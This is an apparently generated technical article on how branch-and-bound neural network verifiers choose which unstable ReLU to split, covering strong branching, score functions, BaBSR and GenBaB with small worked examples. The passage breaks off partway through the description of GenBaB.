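# Branching heuristics for choosing which ReLU to split in neural network verification

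## Background: bounds, unstable ReLUs and the choice of a split

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in some region. A common requirement is robustness, for example that an image classifier keeps its label when no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount. Most of the work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn an input z into max(z, 0). Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the requirement.

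The leading complete verifiers work by branch and bound (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The verifier computes a quick, pessimistic estimate of the network's output. If the estimate is too pessimistic to settle whether the property holds, the verifier picks one ReLU, splits the problem into the case where that ReLU outputs zero and the case where it passes its input through, and estimates the output again in each case. A branching heuristic is the rule that picks the ReLU. Current rules range from trying every candidate to scoring candidates with a trained model, and the choice of rule can determine whether a proof takes seconds or never finishes.

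### What the verifier has to prove

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce all requirements to one canonical form, in which the network has a single output f and the requirement holds if f is positive for every input in a box. This usually takes one extra linear layer. For robustness against one rival label, for example, f is the score of the correct label minus the score of the rival. The verifier then only needs the sign of the minimum of f over the box.

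Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = 2.2 − h1 − 0.5·h2

The output is lowest where h1 + 0.5·h2 is largest. With both ReLUs active, that sum equals 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which has a maximum of 2 at the corner (1, 1). The sum is at most 2 with only h1 active and at most 1 with only h2 active. So the true minimum of f is 0.2, and the requirement holds by a small margin.

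This calculation went through the ReLUs' phases (active or inactive) case by case. Once every phase is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and finding its minimum is a linear program, which solvers handle well. But Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, note that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of phases, and that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

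### Unstable ReLUs and the triangle relaxation

Many ReLUs never need to be split. The verifier first computes pre-activation bounds l and u, which are proven lower and upper limits on the input z of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. A ReLU with l < 0 < u is unstable (also called ambiguous or unfixed). Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2.

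The verifier cannot put the bent ReLU function into a linear program, so it uses a relaxation: linear constraints that allow every true pair (z, h) and some false ones as well. The standard choice comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The upper line has slope u/(u − l) and intercept −u·l/(u − l). The relaxation is exact at z = l and z = u and loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the upper line allows an output equal to the intercept. In the example the line is 0.5z + 1, so the relaxation can overstate either ReLU's output by as much as 1. An older solver, Reluplex, used the looser limit h ≤ u instead of the sloping line. In the example, this would allow h1 = h2 = 2 at once and give a lower bound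 of −0.8 on f, well below the triangle's bound.

### From the triangle to a lower bound in one backward pass

A linear programming solver can minimise f over all the triangles together, but this is slow on large networks. Many verifiers instead use a faster method that runs through the network once, from output to input. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) compares this method to the backpropagation of gradients in training.

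The pass starts with −1 at the output and multiplies by the weights of the last layer, which gives a backward coefficient v for each ReLU. Since f contains −h1 and −0.5·h2, v = 1 for h1 and v = 0.5 for h2. If v is positive, a larger ReLU output lowers f, so the pass replaces h with the upper line to get a lower bound on f. If v is negative, a smaller output lowers f, so the pass uses a line below the ReLU, usually one through the origin.

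For each upper line, the pass subtracts the intercept times v from the bound. The slope times v becomes the coefficient on z, which the pass carries through the weights of the layer below. In a deeper network, the same step repeats at every layer. At the inputs, only a linear function remains, and its minimum over a box is at a corner determined by the signs of the coefficients.

In the example the intercepts cost 1·1 + 0.5·1 = 1.5. The slopes leave coefficients of 0.5 on x1 + x2 and 0.25 on x1 − x2. Altogether:

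f ≥ 2.2 − 1.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.25(x1 − x2) = 0.7 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2

The right-hand side is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals −0.3. The requirement holds because the true minimum is 0.2, but a lower bound of −0.3 does not prove it, so the verifier has to split.

In deeper networks, the verifier must also compute the pre-activation bounds. It treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output and runs the same kind of pass on the layers below it. De Palma and colleagues warn that this can easily become the most computationally demanding part of the bounding.

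### Splitting, bounding and closing

A split replaces a subproblem by two children. In one child the chosen ReLU is inactive, so h = 0 and z ≤ 0; in the other it is active, so h = z and z ≥ 0. The triangle disappears in both, and with it the error from that ReLU. The verifier bounds each child and closes it if the lower bound is above zero, because no counterexample can be inside. It also evaluates the real network at a few inputs, and a single negative value ends the search with a counterexample. Any child still open goes back on the list for another split. (Some verifiers halve the input box instead of splitting a ReLU, which Bunel and colleagues found weaker on large convolutional networks.)

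Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that a plain backward pass treats each ReLU separately and cannot use the constraint z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0 that a split adds; β-CROWN adds a multiplier to the pass for that purpose. De Palma and colleagues treat it as guaranteed that a child's bound never falls below its parent's. Davis and colleagues note an exception for CROWN, a widely used form of the backward pass that adapts its lower lines to l and u, where tighter pre-activation bounds sometimes produce a looser result. The parent's bound remains valid on both children, however, so the verifier can keep the better of the two bounds.

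### Two orders, two trees

The example has only two candidates for the first split. Both have pre-activation bounds of [−2, 2] before any split, and splitting one doesn't change the other's bounds. For every subproblem that either splitting order produces, the table gives the linear lower bound on f that the backward pass computes and the minimum of that bound over the box.

| Subproblem | Function below f | Lower bound |
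|---|---|---|
| No split yet | 0.7 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 | −0.3 |
| h2 inactive | 1.2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.2 |
| h2 active | 1.2 − x1 | 0.2 |
| h1 inactive | 1.7 − 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 | 1.2 |
| h1 active | 1.7 − 1.25·x1 − 0.75·x2 | −0.3 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2.2 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2.2 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.2 |

Splitting h2 first closes both children, and the proof takes 3 subproblems, counting the original. Splitting h1 first closes only the inactive child. The active child still has the original problem's bound of −0.3, and splitting it on h2 completes the proof with 5 subproblems in total.

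The relaxed function reaches its minimum at the corner (1, 1). There x1 + x2 = 2, which is the upper end of the interval for h1, where the triangle is exact. But x1 − x2 = 0, so the relaxation overstates h2 by 1. Multiplied by the weight of 0.5, this accounts for the whole gap between −0.3 and 0.2. Removing the triangle of h1 in the active child therefore corrects no error at that point, even though h1 has twice the weight of h2 in f and twice the intercept term.

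A split can also help indirectly, by settling the phase of other ReLUs. Swisa and Katz give an example with inputs x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], where f = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and an output of −0.5 or less counts as a violation. Making ReLU(2·x1) inactive forces x1 ≤ 0, which forces x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so the other ReLU is inactive as well. The output is then 0 and the whole branch closes. Making ReLU(x1 − x2) inactive first gives only x1 ≤ x2, and the phase of ReLU(2·x1) stays open. (The paper counts the active case as open too, though there x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0 does settle it.)

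### Why a poor choice compounds

The wasted split in the example added only two subproblems because it closed one child. A worse split closes neither child, leaving the verifier with two copies of the problem it split, each needing all of the remaining work.

Suppose the example network had ten more unstable ReLUs, each with its own input and a weight of zero in f, so that none affects the output. A verifier that splits h2 first still finishes with 3 subproblems. If it splits the ten irrelevant ReLUs first, it reaches 1,024 copies of the original problem, each with a lower bound of −0.3. Splitting h2 in every copy then finishes the tree, which has 4,095 subproblems in total. No sensible rule would choose a ReLU with weight zero, but splitting a ReLU that barely changes the bound is nearly as wasteful. Davis and colleagues make the same point about real verifiers, where ineffective splits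 near the top of the search tree lead to duplicated work below.

The time needed to bound each subproblem limits how many a verifier can process. In experiments by Bunel and colleagues on two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each linear program took about 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, which has 1,226 ReLUs. That allows roughly 21,000 linear programs an hour. On the larger network, with 4,804 ReLUs, each took more than 2 seconds, or fewer than 1,800 an hour. Graphics processors have since relaxed these limits considerably, and De Palma and colleagues solve several hundred such problems at once on a single card, but a tree that doubles with every bad split will quickly use up that advantage.

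### A bad split is still a correct one

The choice of which ReLU to split does not affect the correctness of the verdict. Every input to a ReLU is either at most zero or at least zero, so the two children together cover the parent. If the parent contains a counterexample, at least one child does too. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that the original problem has a counterexample if and only if some subproblem has one. Each split fixes the phase of one more ReLU, so the search must end. Once no unstable ReLU remains, a linear program gives the exact answer.

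Even a crude or speculative heuristic therefore cannot cause a false proof, but it can cause a timeout. In practice every verifier runs under a time limit, and returns "unknown" for a true requirement whose tree is too large to finish in time. For false requirements, the order of splits also affects how soon the search finds a counterexample.

Early solvers used simple rules to choose splits. Ehlers's tool, Planet, combined the triangle relaxation with MiniSat, a general solver for Boolean formulas. MiniSat's own selection rule chose which phase to fix next, and it does not use the network's weights or bounds. Bunel and colleagues therefore describe Planet as having no heuristic for prioritising splits. Planet could prove in under two minutes that changing the pixels of a handwritten 3 by up to 8% would not make the network classify it as a 4. With a limit of 12%, it ran for four hours without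 an answer. Reluplex used slightly more information to choose splits. It repeatedly repaired ReLUs whose input and output were inconsistent, and split the ones that needed repair too often.

Bunel and colleagues later tested both tools on convolutional networks that classify digits, using requirements that a mixed-integer programming solver had settled within 100 seconds. Neither tool settled any of them in that time, partly because their bounds were loose. But a third method, reluBaB, also settled none, even though it recomputed tight bounds at every step. It always split the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that had one.

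## Strong branching: measuring the gain of a split exactly

Strong branching tries every candidate split, which is the surest way to find out what each one will do. It splits the current subproblem on each candidate, bounds both children, and keeps the candidate whose children's bounds improve the most. In the running example, a verifier would bound the two children of h1 and the two children of h2, and only the h2 split would close both of its children.

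Strong branching comes from integer programming, where a solver optimises a linear function under linear constraints and some variables must take whole-number values. The solver first solves the linear program without the whole-number requirement. If a variable that must be 0 or 1 comes out at 0.4, the solver splits the problem into a case where it is 0 and a case where it is 1, much as a verifier splits a ReLU into its two phases. Researchers introduced strong branching in the 1990s for large travelling salesman problems, and limited the computation by stopping each trial after a fixed number of solver steps. In *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (2021), Dey, Dubey and colleagues define full strong branching as completely solving the linear programs for both cases, for every variable with a fractional value.

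### The price of one decision

With K candidates, one decision takes 2K bound computations, so a subproblem with 3,000 unstable ReLUs needs 6,000. The verifier can keep the two bounds for the chosen split, which it needs anyway, but it discards the other 5,998.

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) gives timings for a network with 3,172 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable ReLUs. Running trials on only about 140 of them took roughly 200 seconds for a single decision. At that rate, testing all 1,300 would take about half of the one-hour limit for an entire proof. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, trials on 80 of about 480 unstable ReLUs took 45 seconds.

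These figures assume one linear program per child. A complete measurement can take far more computation, because a split in an early layer also changes the pre-activation bounds in every later layer. De Palma and colleagues estimate that refreshing those bounds can take thousands of extra computations for each child, even on a medium-sized convolutional network. Reusing the parent's pre-activation bounds avoids this work but misses part of the gain. Verifiers therefore mostly approximate full strong branching, either by predicting the gains with less computation or by running trials on a few candidates.

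### Turning two gains into one score

A trial produces two bounds, but ranking the candidates requires a single number. Let L be the lower bound on the current subproblem, and let L1 and L2 be the lower bounds on its children. The gains are then L1 − L and L2 − L.

One option is to score each split by the minimum of L1 and L2. This minimum is the proven lower bound on the whole subproblem after the split, so choosing the split with the highest score maximises immediate progress. De Palma and colleagues use the minimum in their heuristic, which aims for splits that improve the bounds of both children. But candidates that each leave one child unchanged all get the same score, even if one of them closes the other child and the rest do not.

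Using the maximum gives a high score to a split that greatly improves the bound in one child, regardless of the other. In the running example, this selects h1, because its inactive child has a bound of 1.2, and results in the longer proof.

Dey and colleagues describe two compromises that are common in integer programming. The linear score is (1 − μ) times the smaller gain plus μ times the larger one, and a recommended value for μ is 1/6. The product score multiplies the two gains. For a given total gain, the product is largest when both children gain equally. Solvers raise any gain below a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, to that constant so that candidates with one zero gain do not all tie at zero.

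Lu and Kumar use an average of the two gains, with a cap:

m = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2L) / (−2L)

Since L is negative, −L is the gain that would bring a child's bound exactly to zero. The measure m is the average gain as a fraction of that amount. It is 0 if neither child improves and 1 if both reach zero. The cap is there because a positive bound already closes a child, and a bound of 1.2 closes it no more thoroughly than a bound of 0.2. In the running example, L = −0.3, so:

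h1: m = (0 − 0.3 + 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.5

h2: m = (0 + 0 + 0.6) / 0.6 = 1

Without the cap, the average gain would be 0.75 for h1 and 0.5 for h2, so the rule would split the wrong ReLU. Lu and Kumar also tried the minimum and the maximum of the children's bounds. They say in a footnote that m performed best, but give no figures.

### When the rules disagree

Suppose a subproblem has a lower bound of −1 and three candidate ReLUs to split, P, Q and R. Splitting P raises the bound equally in both children. Splitting Q or R closes one child but raises the bound less in the other. The last column of the table gives the size of the whole tree if every later split brings the same two gains as the first.

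| Candidate | Children's bounds | Smaller gain | Linear score (μ = 1/6) | Product | m | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.6 and −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 15 |
| Q | 0.2 and −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.360 | 0.65 | 9 |
| R | 0.2 and −0.88 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.144 | 0.56 | 19 |

The minimum rule chooses P, although Q gives a smaller tree. The average measure m correctly chooses Q, but it ranks R above P, so it would make the wrong choice if Q were unavailable. P takes three levels of splits to close every branch, while R produces a chain of nine splits, each closing one child and barely improving the other. The linear and product scores rank all three candidates correctly in this case.

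They would not do so in every case, because the right trade-off depends on how far the bound is from zero. *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* (Le Bodic and Nemhauser, 2015) studies trees in which the same pair of gains repeats at every split. When the gap is large compared with the gains, the size of such a tree grows by a roughly constant factor for each additional unit of gap. The paper's ratio score selects the candidate with the smallest factor, which is about 5.7 for P and 4.5 for R. With a starting bound of −10 instead of −1, R would therefore give the smaller tree.

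The ratio and product scores nearly agree when a candidate's two gains are similar, but the ratio score is more favourable to unequal gains. *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) describes a rule that uses the ratio score if the estimated height of the tree is above 10, and the product score otherwise. Another rule in the same paper scores each candidate directly by the estimated size of its tree.

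### Why the largest gain can mislead

All of these rules are greedy, in that they judge a split by the children's bounds and ignore what later splits could do. This goes wrong when two splits help only in combination. A small change to the running example is enough to show it. Keep h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), add h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1), and let

f = 0.2 − h1 − h2 + h3

The input to h3 is never negative, so h3 always equals x1 + 1 and does not need splitting. The true minimum of f is 0.2. The backward pass gives these bounds:

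| Subproblem | Function below f | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split yet | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| h1 inactive | 0.2 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | −0.8 |
| h1 active | 0.2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.8 |
| h2 inactive | 0.2 + 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.8 |
| h2 active | 0.2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | −0.8 |
| Both inactive | 1.2 + x1 | 0.2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 1.2 − x2 | 0.2 |
| h1 inactive, h2 active | 1.2 + x2 | 0.2 |
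| Both active | 1.2 − x1 | 0.2 |

Splitting h1 or h2 alone gives zero gain in both children, so m is 0 for each ReLU. If the verifier splits h1, the minimum in each child is at a corner where x1 − x2 = 0, and the relaxation still overestimates h2 by 1 there. Splitting h2 first leaves the same error in h1. But splitting both, in either order, proves the requirement with 7 subproblems.

Suppose the network also has ten unstable ReLUs, each with its own inputs, whose splits raise the bound by 0.01 in both children. The bound before any split is still −0.8, and splitting both h1 and h2 still closes every subproblem. Strong branching, with any of the scores above, will split all ten before h1 or h2. This creates 1,024 subproblems, each with a bound of −0.7, and h1 and h2 must still be split in each one, so the finished tree has 8,191 subproblems. Testing pairs of splits would reveal the better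 choice, but 3,000 candidates form about 4.5 million pairs.

### How close strong branching comes to the smallest tree

Such examples don't show how often things go wrong. To find out, Dey and colleagues used dynamic programming to compute the smallest possible tree for integer programs with up to 20 binary variables, and compared it with the trees from several branching rules. The running time of the dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of variables. They tested 100 instances of each of ten problem types. The table gives the geometric mean of the tree size for four of these types.

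| Problem | Smallest tree | Strong branching (product score) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot-sizing | 111.5 | 131.1 | 651.6 |
| Packing | 25.4 | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| Portfolio optimisation | 97.4 | 171.1 | 659.1 |
| Vertex cover | 7.1 | 9.1 | 12.2 |

Strong branching did best among the practical rules on all ten types, and its average tree was always less than twice the size of the smallest. The choice of score mattered little. The product score matched or beat the linear score on eight types, by small margins. This is good evidence that immediate gain is a useful guide on small problems. Dey and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to larger ones, and a verifier may face thousands of unstable ReLUs.

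They prove an upper limit on the size of the strong-branching tree for vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph. No other rule can improve on this limit by much in the worst case. They also construct problems with 2n binary variables where strong branching needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1 subproblems but a different branching order needs at most 4n + 1. With 40 variables, that is more than two million subproblems compared with at most 81.

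The small trees in that construction split on variables that already have whole-number values in the linear program's solution, and strong branching in integer programming does not consider those variables. The closest equivalent in verification is a ReLU whose relaxed output equals its true output at the relaxation's minimum, like h1 in the running example. A verifier does run trials on such ReLUs, but one of the two children still contains the relaxed minimum, so that child's bound does not rise. The ReLU therefore ranks at or near the bottom under the minimum and product scores.

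*Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (2024) proves that tightening the relaxation with a single valid constraint can make the strong-branching tree exponentially larger. The result holds for the product, linear and ratio scores. The tighter relaxation changes the gains, which can lead to a worse sequence of splits.

Averages can also hide bad failures. *Learning in Spatial Branching* (2024) tested a learned imitation of strong branching on problems with nonlinear constraints. The imitation worked very well on most problems but poorly on a significant number of others, so it tended to produce the smallest trees by geometric mean, which gives little weight to extreme cases, but the largest by ordinary mean. The paper suggests that the focus on immediate bound improvement is part of the cause.

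Strong branching's advantage may come only partly from choosing good splits. *Measuring the impact of branching rules for mixed-integer programming* argues that tree size is a flawed measure for sophisticated rules, because their side effects also shrink the tree. For example, if a trial split on a ReLU closes the inactive child, the ReLU must be active in any counterexample. The verifier can add that constraint to the problem even if it then splits a different ReLU.

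*Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) adds further information to strong branching's scores and reports a significant improvement. The benefit is smaller when the same changes are applied to reliability branching, which reduces computation by replacing many of the trials with estimates from past splits.

There is much less evidence for neural networks. Lu and Kumar describe strong branching as generally one of the best heuristics by number of branches. They ran complete searches with it, testing a subset of candidates at each step, but only to collect training examples for a model that imitates it. They do not report the sizes of those search trees. This model needed less than half as many branches as the best hand-designed rule of the time, which suggests that large immediate gains lead to smaller trees in verification too, but the result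 does not show how far those trees are from the smallest possible.

Lu and Kumar also observed that choices near the end of a search matter much less than earlier ones. Integer programming solvers already put more effort into the early choices. According to Le Bodic and Nemhauser, the standard approach is to use strong branching at the root and the next few levels, then switch to estimates based on the gains from earlier splits.

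## BaBSR: scoring every ReLU in one backward pass

BaBSR estimates the gain from every possible split using a single backward pass through the network. After that pass, it does only a few multiplications per ReLU, whereas strong branching computes two bounds for every candidate. Bunel and colleagues introduced it as the branching rule of a verifier with the same name, which combines branch and bound (BaB) with "smart ReLU" (SR) branching. The estimates are rough, and on the running example they lead to the wrong split. But they take so little computation that later verifiers also use them to pick candidates for more careful tests.

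### Deriving the score from the bound

The score comes from a fast lower bound that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. It is a backward pass like the one in the first section, with a particular choice of lower line. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation bounds l and u, let

r = u/(u − l)  and  c = ul/(u − l)

The upper line of the triangle is then rz − c. Since l is negative and u is positive, c is negative and the intercept −c is positive. Wong and Kolter's lower line is rz, the parallel line through the origin.

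The ReLU contributes a term −v·h to the bound, where v is its backward coefficient. One formula covers both the upper line (for positive v) and the lower line (for negative v):

−v·h ≥ −r·v·z + c·max(v, 0)

The input z is the ReLU's bias b plus a weighted sum s of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting z = s + b gives

−r·v·b + c·max(v, 0) − r·v·s

The first part comes from the bias and the second from the intercept. The pass carries the third part down to the layer below.

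Now split the ReLU. In the inactive child, h = 0, so the whole term disappears. In the active child, h = z, so the term becomes −v·b − v·s. BaBSR ignores everything that contains s and takes the change in what remains as the estimated gain:

inactive child: r·v·b − c·max(v, 0)

active child: (r − 1)·v·b − c·max(v, 0)

The score is the absolute value of the smaller estimate:

score = | min(r·v·b, (r − 1)·v·b) − c·max(v, 0) |

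The verifier splits the unstable ReLU with the highest score. Using the smaller estimate follows the same reasoning as the minimum rule for strong branching.

### Why one pass is enough

Keeping the terms in s would require far more computation. A split changes the coefficient on s from r·v to 0 in one child and to v in the other. This changes the backward coefficient of every earlier ReLU connected to the split one, which in turn changes the bias and intercept terms in those layers and the final minimum over the input box. To account for these changes, the verifier would have to rerun the backward pass from the split layer to the input, once for each child of every candidate.

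Without s, the formula needs only v, b, l and u. The verifier already has the bias b and the pre-activation bounds l and u. One backward pass on the current subproblem computes v for every ReLU in the network, regardless of the number of candidates.

Bunel and colleagues used the more careful method in an earlier rule, BaBSB, which splits the input box instead of a ReLU. It computes Wong and Kolter's bound for both halves of the box along each input dimension, then chooses the dimension with the best result. This is practical for an aircraft controller with five inputs, but a digit image with 784 pixels requires 1,568 bounds. Testing every ReLU this way would take even more in a large convolutional network, which has several times more ReLUs than input pixels.

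They dropped s because they observed that when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes, and the biases do too, the bias and intercept terms of the split ReLU generally account for most of the improvement. The score also ignores any effect of the split on the pre-activation bounds of other ReLUs.

### The wrong choice on the running example

Both ReLUs in the running example have r = 0.5, c = −1 and b = 0. With no bias, the two estimates for each ReLU are equal. Both are 1 for h1, where v = 1, and 0.5 for h2, where v = 0.5. BaBSR therefore splits h1 first, and the proof takes 5 subproblems instead of 3.

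The table compares these estimates with the actual gains. The input term is the minimum, over the box, of the part of the bound that depends on x1 and x2. Before any split, that part is −0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, and its minimum is −1.

| Child | Estimated gain | Change in the input term | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| h1 active | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h2 inactive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
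| h2 active | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimates for h2 are exact. For the active child of h1, removing the upper line recovers the intercept of 1, but the slope on x1 + x2 doubles from 0.5 to 1. Since x1 + x2 can be as large as 2, the steeper slope lowers the minimum by 1 and cancels the gain.

Dropping s means measuring the gain where s = 0 rather than where the bound is lowest. In the running example, s = 0 for both ReLUs at the centre of the box, (0, 0), while the bound is lowest at the corner (1, 1). Removing the upper line of h1 looks useful at the centre, where the line overstates the output by 1, but the line is exact at the corner.

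This also makes the score depend on how the inputs are written down. Let y1 = x1 + 1 and y2 = x2 + 1, so that both inputs run from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1. The ReLUs become

h1 = ReLU(y1 + y2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(y1 − y2)

The network computes the same function as before, with the same bounds and actual gains, but h1 now has a bias of −2. Its estimated gains become 0 for the inactive child and 2 for the active one, so its score drops from 1 to 0. The score of h2 stays at 0.5, so BaBSR picks the right ReLU, but only by luck, because the estimates now describe the corner (−1, −1), which is even further from the minimum than the centre was.

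### When an estimated loss raises the score

Biases have another odd effect, shown here with three separate ReLUs. Each has l = −2 and u = 2, so again r = 0.5 and c = −1.

| ReLU | v | b | Estimated gain, inactive | Estimated gain, active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A is scored as intended: both children have an estimated gain, and the score is the smaller of the two. For B and C, the smaller estimate is a loss of 0.5. A split cannot lower the proven bound, so these negative estimates are errors from dropping s. The absolute value then turns each loss into a score of 0.5, the same score that a gain of 0.5 would get.

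A bigger estimated loss gives a higher score. If the bias of C were 5 instead of 3, with the same l and u, the estimate for its active child would be −1.5, and C would score 1.5, twice as much as A. Setting negative estimates to zero would avoid this.

When v is positive, an estimated loss occurs exactly when the bias lies outside the interval from l to u. Setting s = 0 gives z = b, which for C is 3, above its proven upper limit of 2. At z = 3, the "upper" line has a height of only 2.5, which is below the ReLU's output of 3, so replacing the line with the ReLU appears to make the bound worse.

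ReLUs with negative v always have this problem unless their bias is zero. They have no intercept term, and r·v·b and (r − 1)·v·b have opposite signs, so the smaller estimate is negative and the score is its absolute value.

Splitting such a ReLU often helps little in the original verifier, BaBSR. The verifier bounds each child with a linear program over the triangles, and the lower sides of a triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, match the ReLU exactly. If B is in a network with one hidden layer, a smaller output from B lowers f, so the linear program lowers that output to its true value. As with h1 in the running example, the bound for one child then does not improve unless the split also tightens the bounds of some other ReLU.

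### The backup score and sparse layers

The bias can also hide a useful split. If C had a bias of 2, the estimated gain in its active child would be 0, and so would its score, even though its upper line costs the bound an intercept of 1. De Palma and colleagues describe a backup score for ReLUs like this:

backup score = −c·max(v, 0)

The backup score is the largest error in the relaxed output, multiplied by the weight that the bound places on that output. It ignores the bias, so A and C both get a backup score of 1 and B gets 0. The verifier uses the backup score only when the highest ordinary score is below a threshold. The ordinary and backup scores are identical when all biases are zero, as in the running example, so the backup would not have prevented the wrong choice there.

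The original rule handled low scores differently. Bunel and colleagues found that the scores are unreliable when all of them are close to zero, and that splits in a network's sparsest layer often improve the bound very little. A convolutional layer is sparse if most entries of its full weight matrix are zero, which happens when each neuron takes input from only a small patch of a large image.

If a network has a large convolutional layer of this kind, BaBSR ignores that layer's ReLUs until the scores in all other layers are relatively small. Bunel and colleagues consider the score no longer effective at that point and suggest another method, such as choosing a ReLU at random with a preference for the less sparse layers.

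Their smaller digit classifier has 1,226 ReLUs, with 784 in the first layer and 442 in the rest of the network. Each ReLU in the first layer is connected to a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, so about 98% of that layer's weight matrix is zero. If the rule defers the first layer, it sets aside almost two thirds of the network's ReLUs at the start of the search.

### How BaBSR performed on digit classifiers

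Bunel and colleagues tested the whole verifier on two convolutional networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. They chose random test images and asked whether the predicted digit could change if every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to a given amount. They tested 1,200 cases on the network with 1,226 ReLUs, allowing maximum changes between 0.11 and 0.14, and 1,000 cases on the network with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing maximum changes between 0.14 and 0.175. Each verifier had one hour per case on a single processor core.

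The main baseline was MIPplanet, which gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable and solves the problem with Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver. Gurobi makes the branching decisions. To keep the comparison fair, MIPplanet used the same pre-activation bounds as BaBSR.

The 100-second test was a preliminary round, limited to requirements that MIPplanet could settle in that time. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB settled none of them, and neither did Neurify, which ranks ReLUs by gradients. BaBSB settled some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier that combines fast approximate analysis with integer programming, did about as well as MIPplanet and went on to the full test.

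The failure of reluBaB is weak evidence against choosing the first available ReLU, because reluBaB and BaBSR also differ in how they compute bounds. On the smaller network, reluBaB needs 884 linear programs at each subproblem to recompute the bounds of the 442 neurons after the first layer. A linear program for the full network takes about 0.17 seconds. Those for earlier layers are smaller, but a few subproblems could still easily use up the 100 seconds. BaBSR computes these bounds with interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method, and solves only one linear program per child. Neurify also uses a different bounding method. Bunel and colleagues attribute BaBSR's lead over Planet and Reluplex to its ranking of ReLUs and its ability to stop early when it finds a counterexample, but they did not run BaBSR with another branching rule.

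In the full test, BaBSR performed best overall on both networks. On the smaller one, it was much faster than MIPplanet on easy requirements, but its lead shrank as the requirements got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. On the larger network, BaBSR was well ahead throughout, especially at finding counterexamples to false requirements.

Surprisingly, BaBSR fell behind on the smaller network but not on the larger one. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores stop reflecting the real gains after a certain number of splits. Linear programs take much longer on the larger network, so the search has time for at most a tenth as many splits and may end before the scores become unreliable. This is a conjecture, and the slower linear programs could also have affected MIPplanet. But the same pattern appeared on a separate set of 27 small digit networks, where BaBSR won on easy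 problems and lost on hard ones.

BaBSR did poorly on another set of tests, for which Bunel and colleagues built artificial networks. Each one subtracts the output of one copy of a random network from the output of an identical copy, then adds a positive constant. The output always equals the constant, so it is always positive, as required. But each ReLU has an exact twin, and a split that fixes the phase of one also fixes the phase of the other. BaBSR's score doesn't account for this effect because it assumes that the rest of the network stays the same. Among the methods that split ReLUs, BaBSR and reluBaB did worst on these 81 problems. BaBSRL, a variant that uses the same scores but also tightens the bounds of one layer with linear programs after each choice, did better than both, and MIPplanet did best of all.

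### GenBaB: putting the input term back

The most direct fix is to keep the term that BaBSR drops, but without running a new backward pass for every candidate. GenBaB, introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), does this by using linear functions that the verifier has already computed. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international neural network verification competitions of 2023 and 2024. It can split many kinds of neuron besides ReLUs, including those with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and sine.

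The backward pass that finds l and u for a neuron also gives one linear function of the input x that is always below z and one that is always above it:

p·x + d ≤ z ≤ q·x + e

Normally the verifier keeps only the minimum of the left side and the maximum of the right side, as l and u. GenBaB stores the two functions themselves during the initial bounding, before the search begins. To score a candidate, it then does the following for each child:

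1. It replaces the neuron's relaxation with the one that would apply after the split. This gives a new coefficient on z and a new constant.
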